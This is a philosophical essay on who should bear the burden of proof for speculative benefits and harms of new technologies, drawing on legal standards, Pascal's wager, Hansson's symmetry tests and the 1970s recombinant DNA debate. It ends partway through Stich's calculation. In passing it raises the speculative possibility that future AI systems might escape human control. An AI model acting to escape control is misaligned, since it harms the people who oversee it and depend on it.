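# Burdens of proof for speculative benefits and speculative harms in technology debates

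## What a burden of proof is and what makes a claim speculative

A burden of proof is a rule about who loses when the evidence does not settle a question. Courts have explicit rules of this kind, but debates over new technologies mostly lack them. Promoters tend to ask critics to prove that a technology is dangerous, while critics ask promoters to prove that it is safe. If the technology is new enough, neither can be proved, and the choice of who carries the burden may decide the argument.

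In the early 2000s, nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, drew predictions of both benefits and harms. Its most fervent promoters described cheap solar energy, devices in the bloodstream that attack cancer cells or clear clogged arteries, synthetic organs, and even, according to companies that freeze the dead, the revival of frozen bodies. Its critics described tiny eavesdropping devices, robot soldiers, implants that control their wearers, and self-replicating machines that might replace the human race. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson compared these predictions in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) and noticed that each camp saw clearly how uncertain the other's predictions were but played down the uncertainty in its own.

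A promoter of the artery-clearing device would need to show that someone can build it, that it works inside a patient, and that it beats whatever treatment would have arrived without it. A critic who fears self-replicating machines would need to show that someone can build them, that they would escape control, and that the precautions people took along the way would fail. Both claims fail if engineers cannot make working machines at that scale, so anyone who demands a blueprint from only one side needs to justify the difference. This is an asymmetry, meaning a difference in the burden or standard of proof applied to claims of benefit and claims of harm, and there may well be a good reason for it.

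### Burden, production and standard

The dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) is about as clean an example as one could want of a burden deciding a case. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a Maryland boy with learning disabilities, thought the public schools' plan for him inadequate. They enrolled him in a private school and sought the cost of it. An administrative judge heard three days of evidence, found it close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the schools. A federal court then held that the schools bore the burden. The administrative judge reconsidered, called the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. His view of the evidence had hardly moved, but the rule for a tie had. (The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the party seeking relief, and the parents lost.)

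According to *Black's Law Dictionary*, quoted in the New York State Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, and also when there is no evidence or the answer is "simply too difficult to find". Arguments about technologies that nobody has built are usually in one of the last two situations.

Lawyers separate the burden of proving a claim from the burden of production, the duty to gather and present evidence. The two can fall on different parties. In some jurisdictions, according to the legal summary *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. A government could likewise make a company run and publish safety tests while requiring the regulator to prove the product is dangerous before banning it.

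The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a court, or anyone else, accepts a claim or acts on it. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described three levels in American law. Ordinary civil suits over money require a preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim is more likely than not to be true. Courts use the middle level, "clear and convincing" evidence, for matters such as fraud and deportation. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

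Texas wanted to commit Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous, so the case depended on a forecast. He asked for the criminal standard of proof. The Court chose the middle standard instead, partly because psychiatric judgement is so uncertain that a state might never meet the criminal standard, even for patients who badly needed treatment. The same problem arises in debates about technology. Nobody can prove with near certainty that a future event will happen, so any side required to do so will lose.

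The standard of proof also determines how much the burden affects outcomes. If a claim only has to be more likely than not, the burden decides little besides cases where the evidence is evenly balanced, which the Court in *Schaffer* thought would be very few. If the standard is 90 per cent, the side with the burden loses even when its claim is 85 per cent likely to be true.

### What to believe and what to do

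Burdens of proof are rules for making decisions, and a person can decide to guard against something without believing it will happen. In *Insurance*, Collins considers a million-dollar house with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down and an insurer who offers full cover for $1,100. The expected loss is $1,000, so an owner who cares only about averages declines, while a more cautious owner pays the extra $100. Both are 99.9 per cent confident that the house will not burn down, and they differ only in how much they mind a ruinous loss.

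Criminal courts work in a similar way. A court acts as if the accused were innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise, but Dare and Kingsbury (2008) point out in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that it takes no position on whether the accused is actually innocent. They argue that unequal burdens belong mainly in practices with some aim other than truth, such as protecting rights or preventing injury. Their example is a handyman whose ladder is too short. If the householder offers another, the handyman may fairly ask for an assurance that it is safe, because a fall would be much worse than leaving the gutters uncleaned. In an inquiry aimed at truth, they think everyone has an equal duty to give reasons, except in special cases where an uneven rule helps to bring out the truth.

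Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, give the reasoning behind this. Evidence that raises the probability of a statement lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount, so a person who only wants to know the answer cannot demand stronger support for one than for the other. The burdens become uneven when one mistake would be worse than the other. A driver who is late for an appointment and reaches an unfamiliar fork loses as much by wrongly turning left as by wrongly turning right, and should go where the evidence points. The gutter cleaner's possible mistakes are far from equal. If an insurer requires a safety test that nobody has run, he can rationally believe the ladder safe and still be right to stay off it. Aijaz and colleagues allow one kind of unevenness even when truth is the only aim, because it may be one party's turn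 to supply the arguments, which is close to the burden of production in law.

The ladder is an easy case, though, because leaving the gutters dirty does almost no harm. When the thing left undone is a cancer treatment, people may lose a great deal whether they proceed or hold back, and the example is much less helpful.

The history of stomach ulcers raises both questions. Doctors in the early 1980s blamed ulcers on excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting a link to a bacterium in 1983, and in 1988 a controlled trial supported them, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury count this as a misplaced burden, because the acid theory was treated as the default and the bacterial theory needed overwhelming evidence to replace it. They also report a defence of the doctors, which is that acid-reducing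 drugs healed about 95 per cent of ulcers within several weeks, with few side effects, and the antibiotics were harsher. Both readings could be correct, since the evidence may have justified believing Marshall and Warren some years before it justified changing the treatment.

Some philosophers doubt that belief and action can be separated so neatly. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, is drawn to the view that stakes affect what it is rational to believe, so that someone about to eat a red-and-white mushroom needs more evidence to believe it is safe than someone walking past it. But both people have the same evidence and could agree on how probable it is that the mushroom is safe, even though the eater needs that probability to be higher. On either view, then, we can separate the question of how probable the evidence makes a harm or benefit from the question of how probable it must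 be to justify belief or action.

### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Asking how probable an outcome is assumes that someone can put a number on it. Decision theorists call a situation "risk" when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as with the insured house. They call it "uncertainty" when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but has only vague probabilities for them, or none.

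When people know the possible outcomes of a choice but not their probabilities, two respectable decision rules can lead to opposite choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* borrows an example of such uncertainty from Hansson. People can add iron acetate to a dying lake or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, some think the lake will recover without iron, and some think it will die even with iron. The iron would also do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the lake's death is scored at −12 and the harm to animals at −5, the worst outcome is −17 with iron and −12 without it, so a person who wants to avoid the worst case does nothing. A person who wants to minimise regret, the gap between the result and the best result available in hindsight, adds the iron, because regret could reach 7 for doing nothing but only 5 for adding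 iron.

Hansson uses "great uncertainty" for situations with even less information. The decision-maker may not know what the options are, what their outcomes could be, whether to rely on the experts, or how to value the outcomes. He placed the nanotechnology of 2005 in this category. Nobody knew whether engineers could ever build the disputed devices or what the devices would look like, and earlier technologies were little help in predicting how people would react to them. Hansson thought the tools of professional risk analysts, who estimate things like the chance that a chemical causes cancer, had little to offer here.

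A speculative claim is about an effect that has never occurred and whose probability nobody can estimate from a record of similar cases. A warning that a newly opened bridge could collapse need not be speculative, even though that bridge has never collapsed, because engineers have a long record of other bridges.

A speculative claim can still be true or even likely, although people often use the word to dismiss claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) quotes critics who do this, including Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who was sceptical of speculative and futuristic predictions about AI's future capabilities. Some of those predictions may be wrong, but a promised cure is speculative in the same sense as a predicted catastrophe if neither has a record behind it.

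### Three grades of claim

Speculative claims vary widely in how well they are supported. The weakest kind is a bare possibility that a technology could lead to some effect, with no explanation of how. Hansson calls an argument that rests only on such a possibility a mere possibility argument, and he proposes two symmetry tests for weeding out the weak ones. A stronger kind of claim includes a mechanism, a chain of steps from the technology to the effect that other people can inspect and challenge. The strongest kind includes an estimated probability.

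Hansson's imaginary conversation about smoking moves from a mere possibility to a probability. One speaker warns that cigarettes can kill. The other replies that eggs, meat and milk can too, if the newspapers are right, and that nobody can give up everything. The comparison with eggs fails once the first speaker adds that about half of smokers die prematurely from smoking.

For a technology that does not exist yet, no such figure is available, and the middle grade is often the best anyone can do, though it is still very useful. Some advocates of nanotechnology argued that it could make desalination cheap. Hansson objected that without a credible outline of how it would do so, this hope supports research in general, since biotechnology might achieve the same result first. An outline would have linked the benefit to nanotechnology in particular, and warnings need the same kind of link between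 the harm and the technology.

However, a mechanism does not establish how likely an outcome is. The philosopher David Resnik's account of precaution, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires a threat to be plausible, meaning that scientific arguments such as analogy or explanatory power support it. He allows that people may find a threat plausible and still think it almost impossible. A claim stops being speculative when its probability is estimated from a record of past cases. If the estimate comes from expert judgement, the claim is still speculative, and the number may make it look firmer than the mechanism behind it.

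### Four ways to assign the burden

One option is to put the burden on those who allege harm, so that the technology goes ahead unless critics prove their case. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's argument about AI along these lines. He holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary, and that the people who make it have no testable hypothesis, so he dismisses it as unfounded speculation. People who distrust this rule often cite asbestos, because regulators who waited for proof that it caused lung disease got the proof too late to prevent much of the damage.

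The opposite rule puts the burden on those who promise benefit. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference and declared that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should carry the burden of proof. Their statement is one version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective measures before science has established a harm. Most versions require less than absolute proof of safety, though critics sometimes read the principle as demanding it. The burden in the Wingspread statement concerns safety. Requiring proponents to prove that the promised benefits will arrive would be a different demand, and perhaps a harder one to meet for a speculative technology.

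The usual reason for placing the burden of proof on plaintiffs, which the Court repeated in *Schaffer*, is that they want to change the present state of affairs. That reason does not settle which of these rules to use, because a developer changes the world and a regulator who stops her changes what the law permits. Each can therefore argue that the other is in the plaintiff's position.

A third arrangement splits the work between opponents and proponents. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, would have opponents provide at least some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and proponents provide information about the activity before they get approval. She adds that a company that may sell its product until someone proves it dangerous has a reason not to look for dangers. Sharing suits the burden of production very well but the burden of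 proof less well, because when neither side has enough evidence, the product must still be either allowed or kept off the market. A small trial or a delay makes that choice less stark, but somebody still has to decide what happens by default.

Another option is to assign no burden of proof, so that each person weighs the evidence for harm against the evidence for benefit and follows the balance. This suits discussions meant only to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, which *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) describes as common. It works less well for decisions about speculative technologies, because the weighing requires estimates that nobody has. An analyst who leaves out whatever she cannot estimate in effect counts it as zero, which reintroduces a burden of proof that nobody chose.

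### Four technologies and one question

People have fought over these rules in four cases especially.

- Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, usually so that a bacterium or another cell will copy it. In the 1970s its promoters expected new medicines and better crops, and its critics feared that an altered microbe would escape from a laboratory and spread disease.
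- Nanotechnology deals with matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, and much of it is fairly ordinary materials science. The fiercest arguments concerned tiny machines that nobody had built.
- Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for instance by spreading fine particles high in the atmosphere. Its advocates see a fast way to limit the damage from global warming, and its opponents fear disrupted rainfall, conflict between states, and a sudden jump in temperature if the spraying stopped.
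- Artificial intelligence is software that does work for which people otherwise need their own intelligence, and it is already in wide use. The speculative claims are about far more capable systems, which might end disease and poverty or might escape human control.

In each case somebody has held the promises and the warnings to different standards. The gutter cleaner does too, and rightly, but he would presumably want the same rule if he owned the ladder and a stranger were about to climb it. Someone who says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof should be ready to say so about the claim that a technology will end disease. Someone who would let an unproven harm stop a technology should be ready to say whether an unproven benefit could ever be enough to start one and, if not, why harm is different. So the question for all four technologies is which differences in treatment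 follow from a rule that its holder would also apply when it favours the other side.

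## Arguments from mere possibility

In the 1970s some opponents of recombinant DNA research thought that the bare possibility of a disaster was reason enough to stop it. The philosopher Stephen Stich (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, called this the "doomsday scenario" argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Even a low-risk experiment could end in catastrophe. It might, for instance, turn *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, into a killer that the human body cannot fight off.
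2. Such a catastrophe could destroy society or even the species, which is so bad that no work with any chance of causing it is worth the risk.
3. So all recombinant DNA research should stop.

Stich granted the first premise, since nobody could guarantee that a catastrophe would not happen, but he still called the argument a sophistry. It relies on the general principle that people should prohibit anything that might lead to such a catastrophe, and he doubted that anyone would take this principle seriously after seeing it in writing. A chemist's next compound might be an uncontainable carcinogen far more dangerous than plutonium dust. An experiment in artificial pollination might produce a weed that ruins the world's grain harvest a decade later. The principle would therefore ban almost all scientific research and many ordinary activities.

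Anthony Mazzocchi, spokesman for an American union of oil, chemical and atomic workers, argued this way in 1977. Stich quotes him as saying that if a runaway microbe had even the smallest possibility of occurring, "we must assume it will occur". A more careful opponent could reply that gene splicing is more dangerous than artificial pollination, which may be true. But that reply depends on how probable the harm is, and the doomsday argument was supposed to work for any probability above zero.

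Stich was more sympathetic to a milder principle, that an activity should stop unless people know "with considerable assurance" that the probability of disaster is very low. This puts the burden of proof on the researchers, but they could at least try to meet it, for instance by estimating the chance of each step that an epidemic would require. But he found it odd that the principle leaves out the benefits of the activity.

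### Pascal and the jealous god

Stich's other objection starts from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is the best bet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets it out, a believer gains an infinite reward if God exists, and everything else at stake is finite. If p is the probability that God exists, and f is whatever the believer gets if God does not exist, the expected value of believing is

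∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞

however small p is, provided it is above zero. The expected value of not believing is finite, so belief is the better bet. The doomsday argument has the same structure with the sign reversed, because a loss without limit swamps everything else even when its probability is tiny.

The best-known reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could make the same argument just as well. Stich imagined a jealous god who damns people if and only if they are Christians. Such a god is very improbable, but if it is possible, the Christian also risks damnation, and the wager no longer favours either choice.

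Stopping research can also end in disaster. In Stich's example, a change in the climate threatens famine, and only rapid genetic changes to crops could prevent it. A society that had given up recombinant DNA research years before would not know how to make those changes.

Suppose the catastrophe in the doomsday argument would cause a loss of L, and that its probability is p if the research goes ahead and q if it stops. The expected loss is pL with the research and qL without it. If L is infinite, both expected losses are infinite and comparing them is useless. If L is enormous but finite, going ahead increases the expected loss by (p − q)L, so it is worse only if p is greater than q. The doomsday argument gives a reason to think that p is above zero, but not that it is greater than q.

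Some defenders of Pascal's wager have replied to the many-gods objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schlesinger would choose the most probable of the gods who offer infinite rewards, and Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods that no tradition supports. An opponent of the research could likewise argue that a laboratory epidemic is more probable than a famine that only gene splicing could prevent. She might well be right, but she would then be offering evidence about p and q and would no longer be claiming that possibility alone is enough.

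### The pistol

Hansson put arguments of this kind into a general form. In the negative version, A can lead to B, B would be bad, and so nobody should do A. In the positive version, B would be good, and so somebody should do A. If A is developing nanotechnology, the bad outcome might be a new means of mind control and the good outcome a device that clears arteries. The positive version has the same gap as the doomsday argument. It needs a principle that people should do anything that might lead to a great good, which would commit them to nearly every research project proposed.

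Some arguments from mere possibility are good, though. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should still put it down. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) includes a similar case in which Hansson has checked a revolver himself and would say he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no.

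Hansson compares the pistol with an argument for stopping research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because the devices might turn out to be toxic after many years of use. He finds this argument much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. Few decisions about technology are as easy as the one about the pistol. The visitor gives up only a moment's fun by putting it down, and leaving the trigger alone could not plausibly kill him. The visitor also knows how pistols kill people, and is unsure only whether this one is loaded.

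Anyone can invent possibilities without limit. Almost any action or failure to act could start a quarrel that grows into a war. People therefore hear only a selection of the possibilities. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), warns that this selection is especially likely to be biased when passionate or well-funded people have mobilised on only one side. He quotes the philosophers Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, who suggest treating most possibilities of this kind "as reasonable until proven otherwise". Nobody could meet that burden of proof, because people can always invent more possibilities.

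### The two symmetry tests

In Hansson's test of alternative effects, one checks whether the same action could have an opposite result. The original argument fails if the opposite result is no less plausible and at least as important. In the test of alternative causes, one checks whether the same result, or an equally important one, could occur if nobody takes the action.

Some people fear that nanotechnology will lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour. Hansson points out that it could also lead to implants that restore movement and bodily sensation to disabled people. If the two possibilities are equally plausible and equally important, they cancel out and give no reason either to stop or to go ahead. Whether they are equally important is a question about values, and someone who thinks mind control is far worse than paralysis can reasonably say that the fear is still a reason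 to stop.

Hansson also considers flying robots the size of insects. Critics fear armies would use them to attack. A defender could reply that states would use them to gather intelligence, and that states which know more about each other are less likely to go to war. The critics could then bring up terrorists, and the defender could say that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves the dispute unsettled, but the two sides are now having a much better discussion, about who would use the robots and how.

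Critics of nanotechnology fear a "nano divide" between people who have access to it and people who do not. This harm fails the test of alternative causes, because the world already has large gaps in sanitation, food, medicine and computing, and if nanotechnology lost its funding, the technologies funded instead would probably open new ones. The cheap desalination that promoters hope for fails the same test because, as Hansson objects, biotechnology might provide it first.

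The result for the nano divide depends on where the money would otherwise go. If it would go to other inventions for rich countries, a similar gap opens anyway. If it would go to sewers in poor countries, the gap might shrink, and nanotechnology's critics have a fair point. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls symmetry arguments weak and preliminary for a related reason. They draw on only some of the possible effects of each option, and a fuller analysis will make them obsolete.

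### A hope and a fear

Readers can apply the tests to any hope and any fear. Stich mentions, for example, the hope that recombinant DNA research will produce wheat that can use nitrogen from the air, so that farmers need less fertiliser, and the fear that it will cause an epidemic.

Both arguments do poorly on the test of alternative effects. The new wheat might spread as a weed and reduce harvests, and research that might cause an epidemic might also produce a vaccine against one. Without more detail, nobody can say that these opposite results are less plausible than the original ones.

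The result of the test of alternative causes depends heavily on how one describes the effect. Ordinary breeding cannot put a bacterium's nitrogen-fixing genes into wheat, so if the effect is "wheat with bacterial genes", the hope depends on recombinant DNA. But people want such wheat because they want cheap food, and many other inventions could make food cheaper. Similarly, only a laboratory can cause an epidemic of a laboratory-made strain, but people fear dying in any epidemic, and epidemics also have natural causes. Someone can therefore make the harm pass the test and the benefit fail by describing the harm narrowly and the benefit broadly, or get the opposite result by switching the descriptions.

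A fair way to assess speculative benefits and harms is to describe each effect by what makes it good or bad, and then ask whether the research makes that more likely. Both sides then have to do more than repeat that an effect is possible. The advocate has to explain how the genes would work in a plant and why the wheat would be better than fertiliser. The critic has to explain how a dangerous strain would arise, escape and compete with wild bacteria.

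### Five steps, and a possible bias in the fourth

By 2011 Hansson had made the symmetry tests part of a longer procedure:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may make some of them more specific and refute others.
3. Apply the two symmetry tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, by their novelty, by whether their effects have limits in space and time, and by whether they interfere with complex systems.
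5. Imagine looking back on the decision from the future, and choose a course of action that people will then be able to defend.

Scientific evaluation can settle much before the other steps are needed. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, feared that it could destroy the Earth, but particles from space with the same or higher energies constantly hit the planet. Hansson also discusses the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Studies found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has described a plausible mechanism. Scientists cannot rule out with complete certainty that the vaccine causes autism, but they cannot rule this out for merry-go-rounds or strawberry ice cream either. It is equally possible, in this minimal sense, that the vaccine protects against autism.

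The fourth step is harder to apply evenly. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, explains its criteria as a guide to when people should take unknown dangers seriously and does not discuss unknown benefits. Suppose somebody wants to release a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better and will eventually replace the common one. Hansson thinks people could reasonably refuse because of effects nobody has thought of, even if every specific worry has an answer. He takes a different view of a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark, because bridges are familiar and nuclear war could conceivably follow whether or not it is built.

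Novelty seems to support a promoter's appeal to unknown benefits as well as it supports a critic's appeal to unknown harms, since new phenomena can bring good surprises or bad ones. A benefit without limits in space or time, such as the permanent end of a disease, is also worth more than a local and temporary one. These two criteria show how much may be at stake, but not whether to expect good or harm.

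Interference with complex systems is different. Hansson argues that ecosystems and the atmosphere have reached some kind of balance, which people may be unable to restore after a major disturbance. If living things depend on that balance, a blind change is probably more likely to hurt them than to help. So an asymmetry returns at this step, but for a reason that a promoter can challenge in a particular case by showing that the system is already failing. People who never apply the fourth step to benefits bring back a burden of proof against new technology without giving any reason for it.

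Caution about unknown dangers can also prevent people from learning whether the dangers are real. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert all the water on Earth and end life on the planet. Researchers soon showed that polywater does not exist. Hansson points out that if they had obeyed the warning, they would not have tried to repeat the original experiments, and we might still not know whether polywater exists.

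### Many muggers

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) applies the many-gods reply to a modern puzzle. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains ten livres, and promises to use magic powers to reward him. Suppose Pascal thinks the chance of getting the reward is one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, so the expected gain is 100 days. Whatever probability Pascal names, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the deal look good.

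Hiller and Hasan answer that there could be many muggers. Another magical being might give Pascal the same 1,000 quadrillion days for keeping his wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely, so the two possibilities cancel out and he can keep his money. The trick worked because the mugger drew attention to remote possibilities on only one side of the choice.

Pascal still cannot ignore a possibility merely because it is improbable. In Hiller and Hasan's example, a car journey adds a little greenhouse gas to the air. This might conceivably make the world better, but it is more likely to make the world worse, so the driver should count the risk. The mugger might also knock Pascal out. The chance of this happening in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, but Pascal sensibly takes several steps back because doing so lowers the chance at every moment.

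The reply also works only if the two sides balance almost exactly. The mugger objects that he is present and has given his word, which should make him slightly more credible than an imaginary rival. If he is right by even a tiny margin, a large enough reward makes (p − q)L large again, and one character in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue admits that Pascal should then perhaps accept. Hiller and Hasan answer that anyone with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet, so asking for one is evidence against the promise. That seems right about muggers, but it doesn't help with an engineered microbe, where the evidence may slightly favour one side without anyone being able to say by how much. The question then becomes how strong evidence should be when the stakes are vast.

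### Mechanisms that favour one option

A possibility deserves weight in a decision when a specific mechanism gives people reason to think it is more likely under one option than under the others, even if they cannot estimate the probabilities. The risk of a pistol firing clearly qualifies, because pulling the trigger releases a bullet and putting the pistol down does not. When both sides have a mechanism, as they may with brain implants, they have to compare how plausible the steps are and how much each result matters.

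The altered earthworm is a hard case because its opponents cannot name the harm they fear. They can say that releasing the worm, unlike keeping it in the laboratory, would irreversibly change soils across a huge area. That is specific enough to count for something, though for less than a harm that people can trace step by step. A promoter could fairly ask for similar credit for benefits nobody has thought of yet, if she can show just as specifically what people could not discover without her technology.

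## Recombinant DNA: how the burden was set and what later evidence showed

To splice genes, biologists use restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that cut DNA at particular places and leave ends that can rejoin. If they cut DNA from two species in the same way and mix the pieces, some pieces from one join to pieces from the other. One of the pieces is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. The biologists then put the joined DNA into a bacterium, usually *E. coli*, which copies the foreign gene whenever it divides.

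By the mid-1970s researchers had put toad and fruit-fly genes into *E. coli*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, wrote in its draft environmental review, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), that almost any gene from any organism could probably be put into the bacterium too. The use of *E. coli* worried people because it lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

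### From a pause to a set of rules

Biologists who did recombinant DNA research were the first to ask for restrictions on it. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that bacteria copy. The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile research.

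For those experiments, the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted to go ahead, but it was lighter than a demand for proof of safety. The pause would end once scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading, so good containment would be enough. The signatories also asked NIH to oversee a programme of experiments on the hazards, which put much of the burden of production on a public agency. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

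In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work should proceed, with containment matched to the estimated risk and stricter at first than later. They still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. For the rest, researchers no longer had to wait for better evidence about the hazards, but they had to contain the work. If they relied on weakened bacteria that could hardly live outside a laboratory, they had to test them rigorously first.

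In June 1976, NIH turned these recommendations into detailed, stricter guidelines (NIH 1976). The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed facility with air locks and showers. NIH prohibited some experiments and any deliberate release of altered organisms. For riskier work, its advisory committee had to certify the weakened bacteria before anyone could start.

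These rules applied only to research that NIH paid for. Other federal agencies later adopted them for their own grants, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but a company spending its own money had no legal duty to follow them.

American law normally requires an environmental review before a federal agency issues guidelines like these. NIH's director issued them before the review was complete. He thought dangerous organisms were more likely to escape while there were no rules, so waiting for evidence before adopting a precaution carried its own risk.

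Critics objected to the rules and to the people who wrote them. David Hogness, who led an NIH subcommittee that drafted guidelines, was himself putting unidentified fruit-fly genes into bacteria. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, compared this to "having the chairman of General Motors write the specifications for safety belts", as Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977. The Harvard biologist Wald, in *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, doubted that anyone could enforce the rules. Every level of containment required insect control, and his building was infested with ants that nobody could get rid of. He also cited 423 infections and three deaths over 25 years at the Fort Detrick laboratories, where staff studied dangerous microbes under the most careful containment.

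Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the matter in July 1976. It voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up a review board of local citizens. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under slightly stricter rules than NIH's. The council agreed 9–0 in February 1977, with the support of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban.

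The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) gave the universities a continuing burden of production. They had to check the purity of their bacterial strains, test the altered organisms for antibiotic resistance, look for escaped bacteria in the guts of laboratory workers, and report any unusual illness among those workers. The council also banned the most dangerous classes of experiment from the city.

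Nobody had to prove at any of these stages that the promised benefits would arrive. NIH asked its advisers to balance public safety against potential benefits, but it set no standard of proof for the benefits. This is defensible because a false promise mostly wastes research money, while a missed harm might kill people. But the benefits were a large part of the reason for asking the public to accept any risk, so it would have been reasonable to ask how likely they were.

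### What the evidence was at the time

NIH described both the hazards and the practical benefits as speculative. It knew of no hazardous organism created by gene splicing, and nobody had yet used the technique to make a medicine. Some of the claims had more support than others.

| Claim | Evidence by about 1978 |
|---|---|
| Bacteria that cause an epidemic | No known case. NIH expected most foreign genes to slow a bacterium's growth, but thought that genes for antibiotic resistance could help it survive. |
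| Bacteria that spread tumour viruses | Some viruses were known to insert their DNA into animal chromosomes. Whether bacteria could deliver that DNA to an animal was unknown. |
| Cheap human insulin | Bacteria had made somatostatin, a much smaller human hormone. |
| Clotting factor for haemophilia | Nobody had isolated the gene. |
| Cereals that take nitrogen from the air | A few teams had reported bacterial genes working in plants or animals, but many others could not repeat the results. |
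| Treatments for cancer | Biologists had a better way to study cancer viruses, but no treatment. |

NIH illustrated its point about slow growth with a calculation. If an altered strain starts as 90 per cent of a bacterial population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival, it will fall to one bacterium in a million after about 200 generations. That takes eight or nine days if each generation lasts an hour.

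In 1976 nobody knew whether a bacterium could reliably read a human gene and make the right protein. The hope of using bacteria to produce insulin for diabetics depended on this, and so did some people's fear that insulin-making bacteria would settle in somebody's gut and cause insulin shock. The somatostatin result, which Berger's *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* (1978) counted among the first tangible benefits, made both more credible. Promoters could still argue that the bacteria would not escape or would not survive in the gut, but they could no longer dismiss the fear on the grounds that human genes do not work in bacteria.

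People also disagreed about how much the benefits mattered. Wald thought society could fight cancer more effectively by removing carcinogens from the environment. His argument is a form of Hansson's test of alternative causes. Some advocates implied that giving up such promising research would be a sin of omission. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan, in a 1977 talk printed alongside *Who Decides Who Decides?*, replied that the research was desirable but not morally obligatory, because it was one of many ways to use scientific resources.

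### Stich's chain of events

Stich, who had rejected the doomsday argument, thought that people could still say something useful about the probability of an epidemic. He listed four events that would all have to happen:

- **Creation (A):** somebody makes a bacterium that causes disease.
- **Escape (B):** it gets out of the laboratory.
- **Survival (C):** it can live in nature.
- **Competition (D):** it holds its own against microbes that natural selection has shaped.

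The probability of all four is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

Stich gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose one experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a harmful bacterium. If it does, the chance that the bacterium escapes is 1 in 100, the chance that an escaped bacterium can survive is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that a survivor can compete is 1 in 10. Multiplying these gives a 1 in a billion chance of an epidemic.

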